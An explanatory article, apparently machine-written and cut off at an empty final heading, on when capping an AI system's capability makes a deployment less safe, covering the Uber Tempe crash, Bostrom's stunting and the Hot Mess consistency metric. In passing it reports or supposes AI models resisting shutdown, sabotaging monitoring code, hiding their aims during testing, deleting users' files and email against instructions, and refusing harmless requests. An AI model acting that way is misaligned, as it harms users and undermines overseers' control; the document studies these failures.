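# When limiting an AI system's capability makes a deployment less safe

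## What it means to limit an AI system

A capability limit, or cap, is a deliberate restriction on an AI system's knowledge, inputs, computation, memory, actions or range of tasks. Developers and regulators usually impose caps for safety. Caps often work, but they can also make a deployment less safe. In March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when its software detected, about a second before impact, that it was going to hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's engineers had designed the software not to brake hard at that point because they were worried about false alarms, and the woman died. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, describes this sequence.

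When a limit does add to harm, it is usually because the system is still used for a task it can no longer do well. This is easy to miss because people tend to use "capable", "autonomous" and "in charge" interchangeably.

### Capability, authority and responsibility

Capability is what testing shows a system can do reliably under stated conditions. Authority is what it may decide or do without anyone's approval. A hospital pharmacist, for example, may know exactly which dose a patient needs but have no authority to prescribe it. Responsibility is the job that people rely on a system or person to do, with someone held accountable for any failure.

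A company can change an AI system's authority without changing its capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that ExxonMobil uses for its AI agents, which are programs that plan and take actions through software tools. The scheme rates each agent's capability from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system able to run a whole operation. It rates authority from A1, where a person does the work and uses the agent as a tool, to A5, where the agent acts within set policies and nobody supervises the steps. One of the company's agents finds and repairs gaps in drilling sensor data. It rates C4 because it can turn an instruction to find and fix gaps into a plan and carry out the plan. The company runs it at A3, with a supervisor who approves the consequential steps, because a badly judged repair can corrupt other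 data downstream. The company could also lower it to A2, where it would only recommend repairs, without changing its capability rating.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make the same separation with a thought experiment. They hold the model, tools, computer and user's request fixed and vary only the user's role, from an operator who does all the planning to an observer who mostly watches. They also describe the opposite case, an agent that can do very little because its only tool is a calculator, yet may run in the background all day without supervision.

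A system's capability can fall while its authority stays the same, as when an owner replaces the model behind an agent with a smaller, cheaper one and leaves the agent's permissions alone. Responsibility is the hardest of these to track, because it can shift without any change to the software. Suppose engineers check every recommendation from an advisory tool for a year, find few mistakes and stop checking. The tool and its permissions haven't changed, but the engineers now rely on its recommendations without review, which gives it a responsibility it did not have before.

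A rule of thumb in the design of human–machine systems is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. In ExxonMobil's version, an agent's capability rating caps its authority rating, so a C2 agent may go no higher than A2. If the company cut its data-repair agent from C4 to C2 and left it running at A3, it would break its own rule, even though the cut looked like a precaution. Regulators can address the same mismatch by setting a capability floor, the minimum ability a system must have before anyone may give it a job.

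### The kinds of limit

*Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods for limiting an AI system by whether they act on the training data, the trained model or the deployed system around it. Sorting them by what the system loses is more helpful for judging safety in use.

| What the limit restricts | Example | What it cuts |
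|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A developer removes research on pathogens from the training data | Ability |
| Inputs | A filter blocks certain requests before they reach the model | Ability |
| Model size and computation | ExxonMobil holds each part of its data-repair agent to three or four reasoning steps | Ability |
| Memory | An assistant starts every session with no record of the last one | Ability |
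| Permitted actions | An agent has a calculator but no web browser | Ability, if nobody can release the action in time; otherwise authority |
| Range of tasks | Uber's test cars drove themselves only on mapped routes and at no more than 45 mph | Authority, and part of the job with it |
| Required human approval | A supervisor must agree before an agent starts a repair job | Authority |

In automated driving, limits on range are called the operational design domain, the set of conditions (roads, speeds, weather) in which engineers design a system to work. Uber's software would not start outside the mapped routes, but the ban on driving in heavy rain or snow depended on the driver obeying it. A system also needs a fallback, which is what it does when it reaches the edge of its domain or ability, such as stopping or calling a person. Uber's cars sounded an alert before the mapped area ended,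 then slowed gradually if the driver had not taken over.

Restrictions on actions are hard to classify as limits on authority or on ability. A workable test is whether someone could approve the action in time for it to matter. If so, the restriction limits the system's authority and leaves its ability intact. If not, it removes the ability in practice, even if the hardware could perform the action. The Tempe car had strong brakes, but its software would not use them fully, and a second was too short to ask anyone for permission, so the restriction limited its ability. By the same test, a rule requiring human approval limits ability on any night when the approver is asleep.

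Some caps on computation remove less capability than they appear to. Zheng and colleagues say the reasoning chains are short because language models are unreliable over longer ones. Capability here means reliable performance, so a cap that stops a system at about the point where it would have started to go wrong removes little of it.

The effect of limiting a model's knowledge depends largely on whether the developer has removed an ability or only suppressed it. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, training a model to refuse certain requests mostly suppresses the ability, and a determined attacker can still draw it out. Even "unlearning", which aims to erase knowledge from a finished model, may leave traces that later re-emerge. Honest users then lose an ability that attackers may keep. Siddiqui and colleagues also conjecture that limits of this kind, more than alignment training proper,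 account for most of the performance that models lose in safety training, and they point to models that refuse harmless requests. This remains a conjecture because developers usually do both kinds of training at once and cannot easily separate the effects.

### Bostrom's "stunting"

In AI safety, the idea of protecting people by limiting a system's capabilities goes back chiefly to *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The book divides the ways of controlling machines far more intelligent than people into two families: motivation selection, which shapes a system's goals, and capability control, which restricts what it can do whatever its goals are. John Danaher's summary for the IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, lists four methods of capability control: boxing the system off from the world, giving it incentives to cooperate, setting tripwires that shut it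 down at signs of danger, and "stunting" it by running it on slow hardware, giving it little memory or limiting it to a narrow range of data.

Bostrom thought that a radically stunted system would be safe, and that milder stunting could help during development by slowing the system's gains in ability and letting its makers test it below full power. He did not think stunting could be the main safeguard. A system stunted too little may find a way to make itself more intelligent, and one stunted too much is just ordinary, dumb software. Restricting a system to narrow data also doesn't confine what it can learn to that subject. A database about peptide chemistry holds clues to the instruments chemists use and the state of human science, and a sufficiently intelligent system could infer a great deal from them.

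Stunting one developer's system also does not stop other developers from building unstunted ones. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes a recent version of this objection. It argues that AI at the level of 2010 could not cause a catastrophe, but that a proposal to build nothing better would fail because too many people stand to gain from better systems. *Superintelligence 13*, a post written for an online reading group on the book, likens capability control to slowing down AI research, which delays the problem without solving it. The post concedes that this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled system might be nearly as useful as an uncontrolled one that shared its makers' goals.

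These objections are about usefulness, escape and competition, not about whether heavy stunting makes the stunted system itself safe. It largely does for the danger Bostrom had in mind, a machine that seizes power. But the dumb software at the supposedly harmless end of his dilemma can still be dangerous if it has a job to do, such as running the brakes of a car.

### How systems fail

A competence failure is harm that arises because the system could not do what people intended. A misalignment failure is harm that arises because the system could do what people intended but pursued something else. Misuse is harm that arises because a person uses a working system for a harmful purpose.

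Misuse should be treated separately because good alignment does not prevent it. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. Competence gets less attention in this literature. For example, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks as separate areas but concentrates on the first two.

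A remedy for one kind of failure can make another more likely. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish between harms from incompetence and harms from misdirected competence. Their example is "hallucination", a language model's tendency to state falsehoods as fact. Reducing it means less misinformation, but a researcher who fears an AI takeover may still object, since the change makes a possibly hostile system more competent. A capability limit has the opposite effect, protecting against misdirected competence but making harms from incompetence more likely. Whether the limit is worthwhile depends on which failure was more likely without it. Finding that out takes testing, for instance by checking whether a system's failures are consistent, as in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026).

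Competence failures can be errors of omission, where harm comes from leaving out a needed action, or errors of commission, where harm comes from taking a wrong one. In medicine, under-triage means judging a case less urgent than it is, and over-triage means judging it more urgent than it is. Telling a patient who is having a heart attack to book a routine appointment is under-triage, and it leads to an error of omission.

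*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether AI agents know when to ask for help, classifies more than 3,600 failed attempts, and both kinds of error appear among them. Some agents never made the one call that the task needed. Typically they kept studying a database or codebase until they ran out of steps. Others called the right tool with the wrong input, such as an incorrect table name. A separate category, "alignment", covers agents that pursued the wrong objective or fabricated information to finish the task. That category seems too broad, since an agent that invents a figure because it cannot find the real one may simply have failed at the search. A language model classified the failures, and its labels were very similar from run to run. This is evidence of consistency more than of correctness, although the researchers also checked samples by hand. The step limit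 is itself a cap on computation and may have caused some of the omissions, though a higher limit might only have led to more looping.

The damage from a competence failure depends partly on whether anyone sees it coming. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that when it reports 90 per cent confidence, it is right about nine times in ten. An overconfident system is right less often than it suggests. A brittle system performs well in familiar conditions but fails abruptly outside them, so a good record gives little warning. Limits can make either problem worse. For example, a developer may remove part of a system's knowledge of a subject without reducing its confidence about that subject.

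### Less safe than what?

People who argue about whether a limit makes a deployment less safe often have different comparisons in mind. They might be comparing the limited system with the same system without the limit, a person doing the job, or no service at all.

The second agent that Zheng and colleagues describe shows how much the answer can depend on the comparison. Engineers at ExxonMobil's oil and gas fields have about 20,000 free-text reports to review each year, and the agent searches the reports, reads equipment drawings and calculates equipment sizes. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company lets it give only advice because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. The limited agent is very probably safer than a version that acted by itself, because an engineer can catch a bad recommendation. It is unclear whether it is safer than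 engineers working without it, since that depends on whether they catch more of its mistakes than it catches of theirs. Almost any working tool is safer than having nobody read the reports, which gives sellers an incentive to use "no service" as the comparison.

Sometimes the best alternative is an older safeguard that the new system displaced. The Volvo in Tempe came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched both off while its software drove. The NTSB found that doing so without replacing their full capabilities removed a layer of protection and increased the risk. Comparing Uber's software only with a version that braked harder would leave out the Volvo's own safety systems.

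A limited AI system should be compared with what would happen without it. If a clinic would otherwise have a nurse answering the phone at night, a cautious symptom checker should be compared with the nurse. The same symptom checker could be a clear gain if nobody would otherwise answer, provided that callers do not delay going to hospital because of it.

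## How to tell a competence failure from a misalignment failure

Making a system more capable usually fixes a competence failure but can make a misalignment failure worse. A developer who mistakes a competence failure for misalignment may therefore limit the system's capability and make the problem worse.

A system's behaviour is often consistent with both a competence failure and a misalignment failure. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, imagine a company that catches its coding agent putting a bug into the software that monitors the agent. The bug looks like sabotage, but it may be an ordinary mistake, since language models often do odd things. It helps to check whether the system can do the task when someone asks differently or gives it help, whether its errors repeat in the same direction, and whether they shrink as systems become more capable.

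### Asking differently and giving help

If a system does a task correctly after someone rewords the request, it already had the ability. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, uses this idea to define misalignment. A model counts as misaligned if it gives one output when the user would prefer another, even though it can produce the preferred output and identify which one the user wants. Ability here includes anything that a better prompt or a little extra training would bring out.

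OpenAI's researchers tested Codex for misalignment on 158 short programming problems. They placed three solved examples before each problem, either all correct or all containing a subtle bug. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, although its results after the correct examples showed that it could do better. Instructing it to write correct code regardless helped only a little. The researchers concluded that Codex was misaligned. Its training had taught it to continue a text in the same vein, and buggy code is usually followed by more buggy code. They did not test whether Codex could tell that the user wanted correct code, but assumed that a little training would teach it to recognise the instruction.

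OpenAI also considered a rival explanation, that buggy examples leave the model unable to write good code, but thought this unlikely because the public code Codex learned from is full of such bugs. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gives the rival explanation more support. It tested other models on half-written programs, and on one benchmark they solved 41 to 55 per cent of problems from a clean start but only 0.5 to 3 per cent from a start with a potential bug. Sometimes the models carried on as if the bug were not there, and sometimes they seemed to react to it but could not find a way round it. These failures look like inability. Both readings could be right, because the tests differed. OpenAI put the bugs in other, finished programs, so Codex was free to write a correct answer, whereas the later models had to build on the flawed code itself.

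Rewording the instructions can also clear a system of suspected misalignment. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* rebuilt the set-up and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times in each version, counting anything other than immediate compliance as resistance. Gemini complied in 7 per cent of runs without an instruction to accept a shutdown, and in 84 per cent with one. When it was also told that accepting a shutdown took priority over everything else, it complied every time, even after a warning that a newer model would replace it. The same wording ended the resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind concluded that conflicting instructions explained the behaviour and that the environment offered little evidence of a drive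 to survive.

One critic replied that a model which avoids shutdown in order to finish its task is doing what safety researchers fear. On this view, an explicit instruction may outweigh that reasoning without removing it. This is a fair warning about long tasks, where nobody can write a rule for every conflict in advance. Still, the models were not clearly misaligned by OpenAI's definition, because they could comply but could not tell which instruction the user cared about more. Misreading a request is better classed as a competence failure, though whoever wrote the conflicting instructions shares the blame.

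Aditya and Gerson found that changing the wording was by far their most effective method, but they say its main weakness is that a change may alter more than the tester intends. In one experiment, they asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding email for a company whose files showed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. Kimi raised the problem in 65 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 35 per cent when the researchers removed the ethically troubling material, and to about 3 per cent only when they also removed several other possible motives. Changing the country to Sweden had no effect by itself but lowered the rate once some of the other motives were gone, so anyone testing one change at a time would have missed it. Some cases remain unresolved even after this much testing. In a discussion of *Why did my model do that* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter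 disputed that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour in another experiment. The researchers replied that they regretted wording their conclusion so strongly, since they could not see o3's full reasoning.

The kind of help that fixes an agent's failure indicates its cause. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests repeating the safety-relevant information just before the agent makes its decision. If the agent then behaves well, it had lost track of that information. If it behaves well only after someone gives it an explicit way to ask for more information, it had failed to check. Failures that persist despite both kinds of help are the most likely to come from wrong values. The post predicts that few will persist, but it reports no experiment.

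A system's own account of its reasoning may not reliably show which kind of failure occurred. The scoring instructions in *ConflictBench* (2026), a test of conflicts between people and AI systems, sort failed runs largely by whether the model's written thoughts put human welfare first. They also count a run as an alignment failure if the model's last action directly causes the harm, which would include well-meaning mistakes. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* has a label for agents that knowingly submit bad work, which requires a judgement about what the agent knew. In its explanations, Kimi cited many motives at once, and the one it cited most was not the one with the largest measured effect.

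### Direction and growth

A system that pursues the wrong goal should keep making errors in the same direction, while one that is merely bad at a task will often err in all directions. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) looks for such a pattern in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The study sampled several answers to each question and counted a question as solvable if the model got it right more than half the time. The model attempted questions it could not solve in 20 per cent of cases and refused ones it could solve in 3.4 per cent. The ratio depends partly on how many of the questions were solvable, but such a lopsided error is hard to attribute to random misjudgement.

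Some errors do not shrink as a system becomes more capable. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and this gap grew with model size. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), which collects cases where larger models do worse, notes that the larger versions still wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy examples. Counting only working programs would therefore have suggested that the problem was going away. A better measure is the gap between what a system does and what it can do.

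*No More, No Less* (2026) reports a similar separation between capability and alignment in agents that work at a computer's command line. The researchers planted instructions where the agents would find them, some relevant to the user's task and some distracting. The most common fault was following both kinds. GPT-5.5 had the highest capability score but a comparatively low score for sticking to the task, while Claude Opus 4.7's two scores were much closer together. A buyer therefore cannot infer alignment from a high capability score. The result does not show what happens to one system as it improves, because these models come from different companies and differ in far more than ability.

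### Measuring consistency

*The Hot Mess of AI*, which Alexander Hägele and colleagues published in January 2026 through Anthropic's fellowship programme, turns the check for repeated errors into a measurement. The researchers put the same question to the same model many times. Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Together they make up the error:

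error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is variance's share of the error, added up over all the questions:

error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

The measure runs from 0, when a model makes the same error every time, to 1, when its errors are entirely random. Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model many times. Here the model stays fixed, and the randomness comes from how it generates each answer and, in some tests, from the examples in the prompt.

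The Brier score, one of several error measures in the paper, is the sum of the squared differences between the answer given and the right answer. If a question has four options and A is right, the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0) and an answer of B is (0, 1, 0, 0). The error for B is 1 + 1 = 2, as it is for any other wrong choice.

| How the model answers | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
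|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Evenly among all four | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

For the even guesser, bias squared is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Each single answer is as far from the average as the right answer is, so the variance is also 0.75. Pure guessing therefore scores 0.5, and a model can score near 1 only if its average is close to the right answer.

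The last row shows a weakness in the measure. That model makes only one kind of mistake, yet it scores as if its errors were almost all noise. A model that gives the same wrong answer with probability *p*, and is otherwise right, scores 1 − *p*. An agent that cheated its user in the same way once in every hundred attempts at a task would score 0.99.

### What *The Hot Mess of AI* found

The researchers took at least 30 samples per question in almost all the tests. The multiple-choice tests were GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. The agent test was SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and unit tests check the repair. The researchers also asked models about safety matters, such as whether they would accept being disconnected or having their goals changed. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family,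 which were current in summer 2025 and are now well behind the best. For a more controlled test, the researchers trained their own small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

The most robust result was that errors became more incoherent on every kind of task as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent but about as accurate as the shorter ones. The same held for repairs that took more actions.

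Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest group incoherence stayed level or rose, though the results were noisy. Gemma 3 followed roughly the same pattern on MMLU, while Llama 3 did not show the rise on the hardest questions. In the controlled test, larger models reduced bias much faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

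The paper also includes an older survey of 15 people. Some listed animals, people, organisations and AI models, some ranked the entries by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. Entries that ranked high for intelligence tended to rank low for coherence. This is weak evidence about machines, since the survey recorded impressions of very different things.

Giving models a larger reasoning budget can also help, even though incoherence rises when a model spontaneously reasons for longer than usual on a question. When the researchers raised the budget, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suspect that a larger budget lets a model go back and correct itself. The fall in incoherence was much smaller than the rise seen with spontaneously longer reasoning. A developer who caps the reasoning budget as a precaution may therefore lose accuracy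 and some consistency.

Averaging several answers, or ensembling, had a larger effect. The researchers drew 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size and bias stayed the same, as theory predicts. Ensembling is useful for a system that gives advice, but much less useful for an agent that deletes files, because deletions can't be averaged after they happen.

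### What a consistent error proves

In Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper, the researchers associate bias with misalignment and variance with accidents, and they expect the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements do not establish that bias indicates misalignment. A model that learned from its training data that Sydney is the capital of Australia will say so every time. Its answers have high bias and no variance, but the cause is ignorance, not a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes this objection to the controlled test, where the smallest models consistently missed the target because they were too weak to follow the path to it.

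Hägele and colleagues separate the bias that arises when a model doesn't do what its training objective rewards from the bias that arises when designers specify an objective that doesn't match what they meant. They believe the second kind was negligible in their tasks, where a right answer or a passing test defined success. They expect it to dominate wherever people specify objectives badly, because greater ability reduces the other errors but not this one. The tests therefore provide little evidence about the kind of misalignment that greater ability would not fix.

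Erratic behavior does not prove good intentions either. A commenter on the critique noted that the best strategy in some games is to act unpredictably, so a perfect player would look incoherent. According to the critique, a system that hid its aims during testing would also be mistaken for a well-meaning but erratic one.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding on reasoning length. For many questions, a short argument may justify only one or two of the options, while a long argument can justify almost any. Longer attempts would then scatter more because of the questions, regardless of the model. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out. The correlation still holds, but it may be weak evidence about how models think.

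One of the researchers conceded in reply to the first critique that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment and that the term "coherence" had misled readers. They suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. Another commenter gave the best defence of the method, arguing that a very able system with a wrong goal could usually identify the best way to pursue it and would use it each time, so its failures should repeat. If able systems fail in scattered ways instead, that counts somewhat against the theory that their abilities are ahead of their alignment. This seems right, but the evidence is weak, especially for rare failures. The measure is most useful for deciding what to test next. Evaluators can reword the task and offer help when an error is consistent, to see whether the system can do better, and start with more samples or averaging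 when errors are scattered.

### Is apparent incompetence really misalignment?

*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, an online essay, argues that many seemingly stupid errors come from wrong goals. It says models hallucinate because training rewards a lucky guess and gives nothing for admitting ignorance, and they flatter users because the people who rate their answers prefer agreement. In both cases the model could produce the better response. Qwen3-32B's habit of attempting questions beyond its ability fits this pattern. If the essay is right, people who conclude from such errors that AI is too weak to be dangerous are underestimating it.

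A commenter replied that the essay defines "misalignment" too broadly. If the term covers any departure from what designers wanted, it includes every ordinary software bug and no longer singles out the new danger of a machine that acts as if it were hostile. Asking the model how sure it is of its answer helps settle this. If it states a falsehood but then rates it as doubtful, it had information that its answer didn't reflect, and the essay's diagnosis of misalignment fits. If it reports being just as sure when asked, the fault is a gap in its knowledge or poor calibration.

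In the essay's main example, a military drone shoots a child, either because it cannot aim or because all the soldiers in its training data wore hats and it learned to shoot people in hats. The essay treats the second drone as misaligned, but it may be unable to tell soldiers from civilians, which would be a competence failure. Testers could check by asking it to label photographs. If it labelled civilians in hats correctly and still fired at them, the problem would be its goal. The essay also calls the drone that cannot aim much safer than the other, which is doubtful if an army sends it to fire at targets in a crowded street.

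*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues that safety researchers focus too much on brilliant machines defeating competent defenders. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) The paper argues that moderately capable systems could do catastrophic harm if the people in charge ignored warnings, leaked the technology or dropped safety measures to save a little money. One of its examples is a bug at OpenAI that reversed a reward signal and trained a model to produce the most sexually explicit text it could. The team was asleep, so nobody noticed until the training run had finished. Much of the incompetence the paper describes is human, and some of the systems it imagines do have bad goals.

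Incident reports give some reason to worry about clumsy systems. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched conversations posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026 and identified 698 incidents of scheming (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals) or related behaviour. In one of the more serious cases, a coding agent that was supposed to clear a cache deleted everything on the user's drive. In another, an agent in charge of a cryptocurrency fund sent about $270,000 in tokens to a stranger who had asked for a tiny sum. Although they were looking for scheming, Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that misread instructions or a failure to foresee consequences may explain the more severe harms better. However, we cannot tell from social media posts how common either kind of failure is, and we can rarely tell from a transcript why an agent acted as it did.

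The best reply to the low-competence view is that such disasters would tend to limit themselves. A commenter on the essay argued that AI that cannot rapidly improve itself is much less likely to kill everyone, and that a large enough disaster would disrupt the chip factories and laboratories that further AI development depends on. This is a reasonable argument about extinction, but it gives no reason to worry less about accidents on the scale of a hospital, a power grid or a war.

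The checks point to a clear diagnosis for two of the failures below and leave the other two open.

| Field | Failure | What the checks suggest | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Uber's software in Tempe kept changing its classification of the woman with the bicycle | Its answers were unstable, and better recognition would have helped | Competence |
| Weapons | Patriot air-defence systems in Iraq in 2003 classified friendly aircraft as missiles | Fixed rules can repeat an error, but better identification would cure it | Competence, even if the error was consistent |
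| Medicine | ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, under-triaged some emergencies in a test | Asking about the same cases in other ways could show whether it recognised the danger | Ambiguous: missing knowledge, or training that favoured the wrong response |
| Language-model agents | An agent deleted email belonging to a director of alignment at Meta while she tried to stop it | Repeating her instructions just before each deletion could show whether it had lost track of them | Ambiguous: lost instructions, or disregard for them |

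## What happens to risk when ability is cut but the job is not

A simple model shows when a capability limit prevents more harm than it causes. The model is only illustrative, and its numbers are invented.

### Adding up the harm

Suppose an AI system and the people around it have to deal with a fixed set of cases, such as patients' messages to a clinic. The expected harm is:

expected harm = harm from the system's errors + (chance of misdirection × damage it could then do) + harm from errors by whoever handles the rest

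Capping an AI system's ability without changing its job raises the harm from the system's errors and lowers the damage that misdirection could do. Misdirection means that the system works well but towards a bad end, because of either misalignment or misuse. Harm from people's errors changes only if people take over some of the system's cases.

If the system keeps every case, a cap lowers the total only when:

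harm from the extra errors < chance of misdirection × reduction in possible damage

If some cases go to people instead, the left-hand side becomes the net change in harm from everyone's errors.

The table shows this calculation for 10,000 cases, assuming one unit of harm per error and a 1 per cent chance of misdirection. A misdirected system could do 10,000 units of harm without the cap and 2,000 with it.

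| Arrangement | System's errors | Misdirection | People's errors | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped, all cases | 10,000 × 1% = 100 | 1% × 10,000 = 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Capped, all cases | 10,000 × 4% = 400 | 1% × 2,000 = 20 | 0 | 420 |
| Capped, easier half only | 5,000 × 0.5% = 25 | 1% × 2,000 = 20 | 5,000 × 2% = 100 | 145 |
| Uncapped, easier half only | 5,000 × 0.1% = 5 | 1% × 10,000 = 100 | 5,000 × 2% = 100 | 205 |

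In the same job, the cap prevents 80 units of expected damage but adds 300 units from errors, so the total more than doubles. The cap would leave the total unchanged if the chance of misdirection were 3.75 per cent, or if the capped system's error rate were 1.8 per cent instead of 4.

The same cap reduces harm when the system keeps only the easier half of the cases. The capped system gets 4 per cent of all cases wrong but only 0.5 per cent of the easier half, so it gets 7.5 per cent of the harder half wrong. People get 2 per cent of the harder cases wrong, so handing those cases to them prevents 275 errors. The uncapped system gets only 1.9 per cent of the harder cases wrong, so handing them to people without capping the system adds 5 units of harm. The cap alone adds 220 units, but capping the system and handing the harder cases to people removes 55.

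This depends on having competent people to take the harder cases. If they got more than 3.1 per cent wrong, perhaps because the clinic had too few staff at night, it would be better to leave the system uncapped and let it handle everything.

The cap looks much better when the possible damage is larger. If a misdirected uncapped system could do 100,000 units of damage, its total would be 100 + 1,000 = 1,100. If the cap still limits that damage to 2,000, the capped system's total stays at 420, so the cap helps even though the job is the same. The two systems break even when the uncapped system could do 32,000 units of damage. A less effective cap, which left a fifth of the damage possible as in the first example, would still reduce the total from 1,100 to 600.

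Bostrom had this kind of case in mind, where the potential damage is so great that ordinary errors hardly matter. Narrowing the job still helps here. With the cap limiting damage to 2,000, confining the system to the easier half of the job reduces the total from 420 to 145, however dangerous the uncapped version would have been.

### How real systems fit the model

Some well-known arguments for restraint cover only misdirection. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) summarises a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer deploys AI safely if and only if the level of capability it can handle safely (its "safety range") is above the level it has reached so far (its "capability frontier"). In that model, holding capability back can never make a deployment less safe. An online post, *There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety*, conjectures that for almost any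 agent that achieves a goal safely, another agent could achieve more of it unsafely. A commenter adds that every agent below some threshold of capability is essentially safe. That claim, like the idea that a heavily stunted system is harmless, leaves out weak systems that still have a job to do, such as the capped system in the second row of the table.

There is good reason to think caps can reduce the damage from misdirection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes many tools for limiting the autonomy, generality or intelligence of systems in safety-critical roles. It also acknowledges that unlearning dangerous knowledge makes models safer but sacrifices some beneficial uses of that knowledge.

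Whether a cap adds many errors depends on which abilities it removes. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of AI agents that damage things while working, found that more capable agents did damage on fewer tasks. This is only a correlation, since the agents also differed in their training. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which scores language models on scenarios about human rights, found that capability helped much less within two model families. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 added 0.71 to the capability score but worsened the score for avoiding harm by 0.09. Moving from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro added 0.61 to capability and improved the harm score by only 0.11. If these abilities contribute little to avoiding harm, a cap that removed some of them might reduce safety only slightly, at least in that kind of work.

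Anyone who wants to use the model on a real system also needs to measure its error rate, which is hard when failures are rare or erratic. The most capable agent in *No Task Fails Every Time* did irreversible damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs, and completed the task properly in the other 27. An auditor who ran that task once would have had an 84 per cent chance of missing the problem. A developer could easily conclude from a few successful runs that a cap had done no harm.

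The model also simplifies by giving every error the same weight. A missed heart attack is far worse than an unnecessary appointment, so a cap that caused a few more errors of omission could do more harm than we would expect from its error rate.

### Users who leave and users who trust too much

The table's totals hold only if users stay with the system and go to the right person when it cannot help, but some will go elsewhere. Suppose the capped system handles only the easier half of cases, for a total of 145, and users take 1,000 of those cases to a substitute that gets 10 per cent wrong. The substitute makes 100 errors where the capped system would have made 5, so the total rises to 240, which is worse than having no cap. About 580 such cases would cancel the cap's benefit.

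There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analysed posts by people who objected when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. The lack of an equivalent alternative made up 17.3 per cent of the reasons they gave. This shows that some users care about what replaces a system, but not where they went or whether they were worse off. A cap could also leave users better off. If a symptom checker refuses to discuss chest pain, its users may rely on a friend's guess or go to an emergency department, and the cap's designers should try to find out which.

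Other users stay but trust the limited system as if it had no limits. If people kept bringing 1,000 of the harder cases to the capped system, it would get 75 wrong, where the staff would have got 20 wrong. Total errors would rise from 145 to 200, the same as before the cap.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance as relying on language models beyond their warranted capabilities. By this definition, capping a system's capability can create overreliance even if users' behavior doesn't change. Users may not notice that the system is less capable, particularly if it writes as fluently as before. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes research in which longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a similar finding that people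 who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low.

Warning people may not solve this. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites an experiment in which a warning about AI as a source of information lowered people's general trust in it, but AI-generated misinformation influenced their reasoning as much as before. Too little trust can also do harm. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* discusses a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI recommendations they should have accepted. If a system can recognise the harder cases, blocking or redirecting them is therefore probably safer than accepting them with a warning.

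### Deferring to a person who makes mistakes

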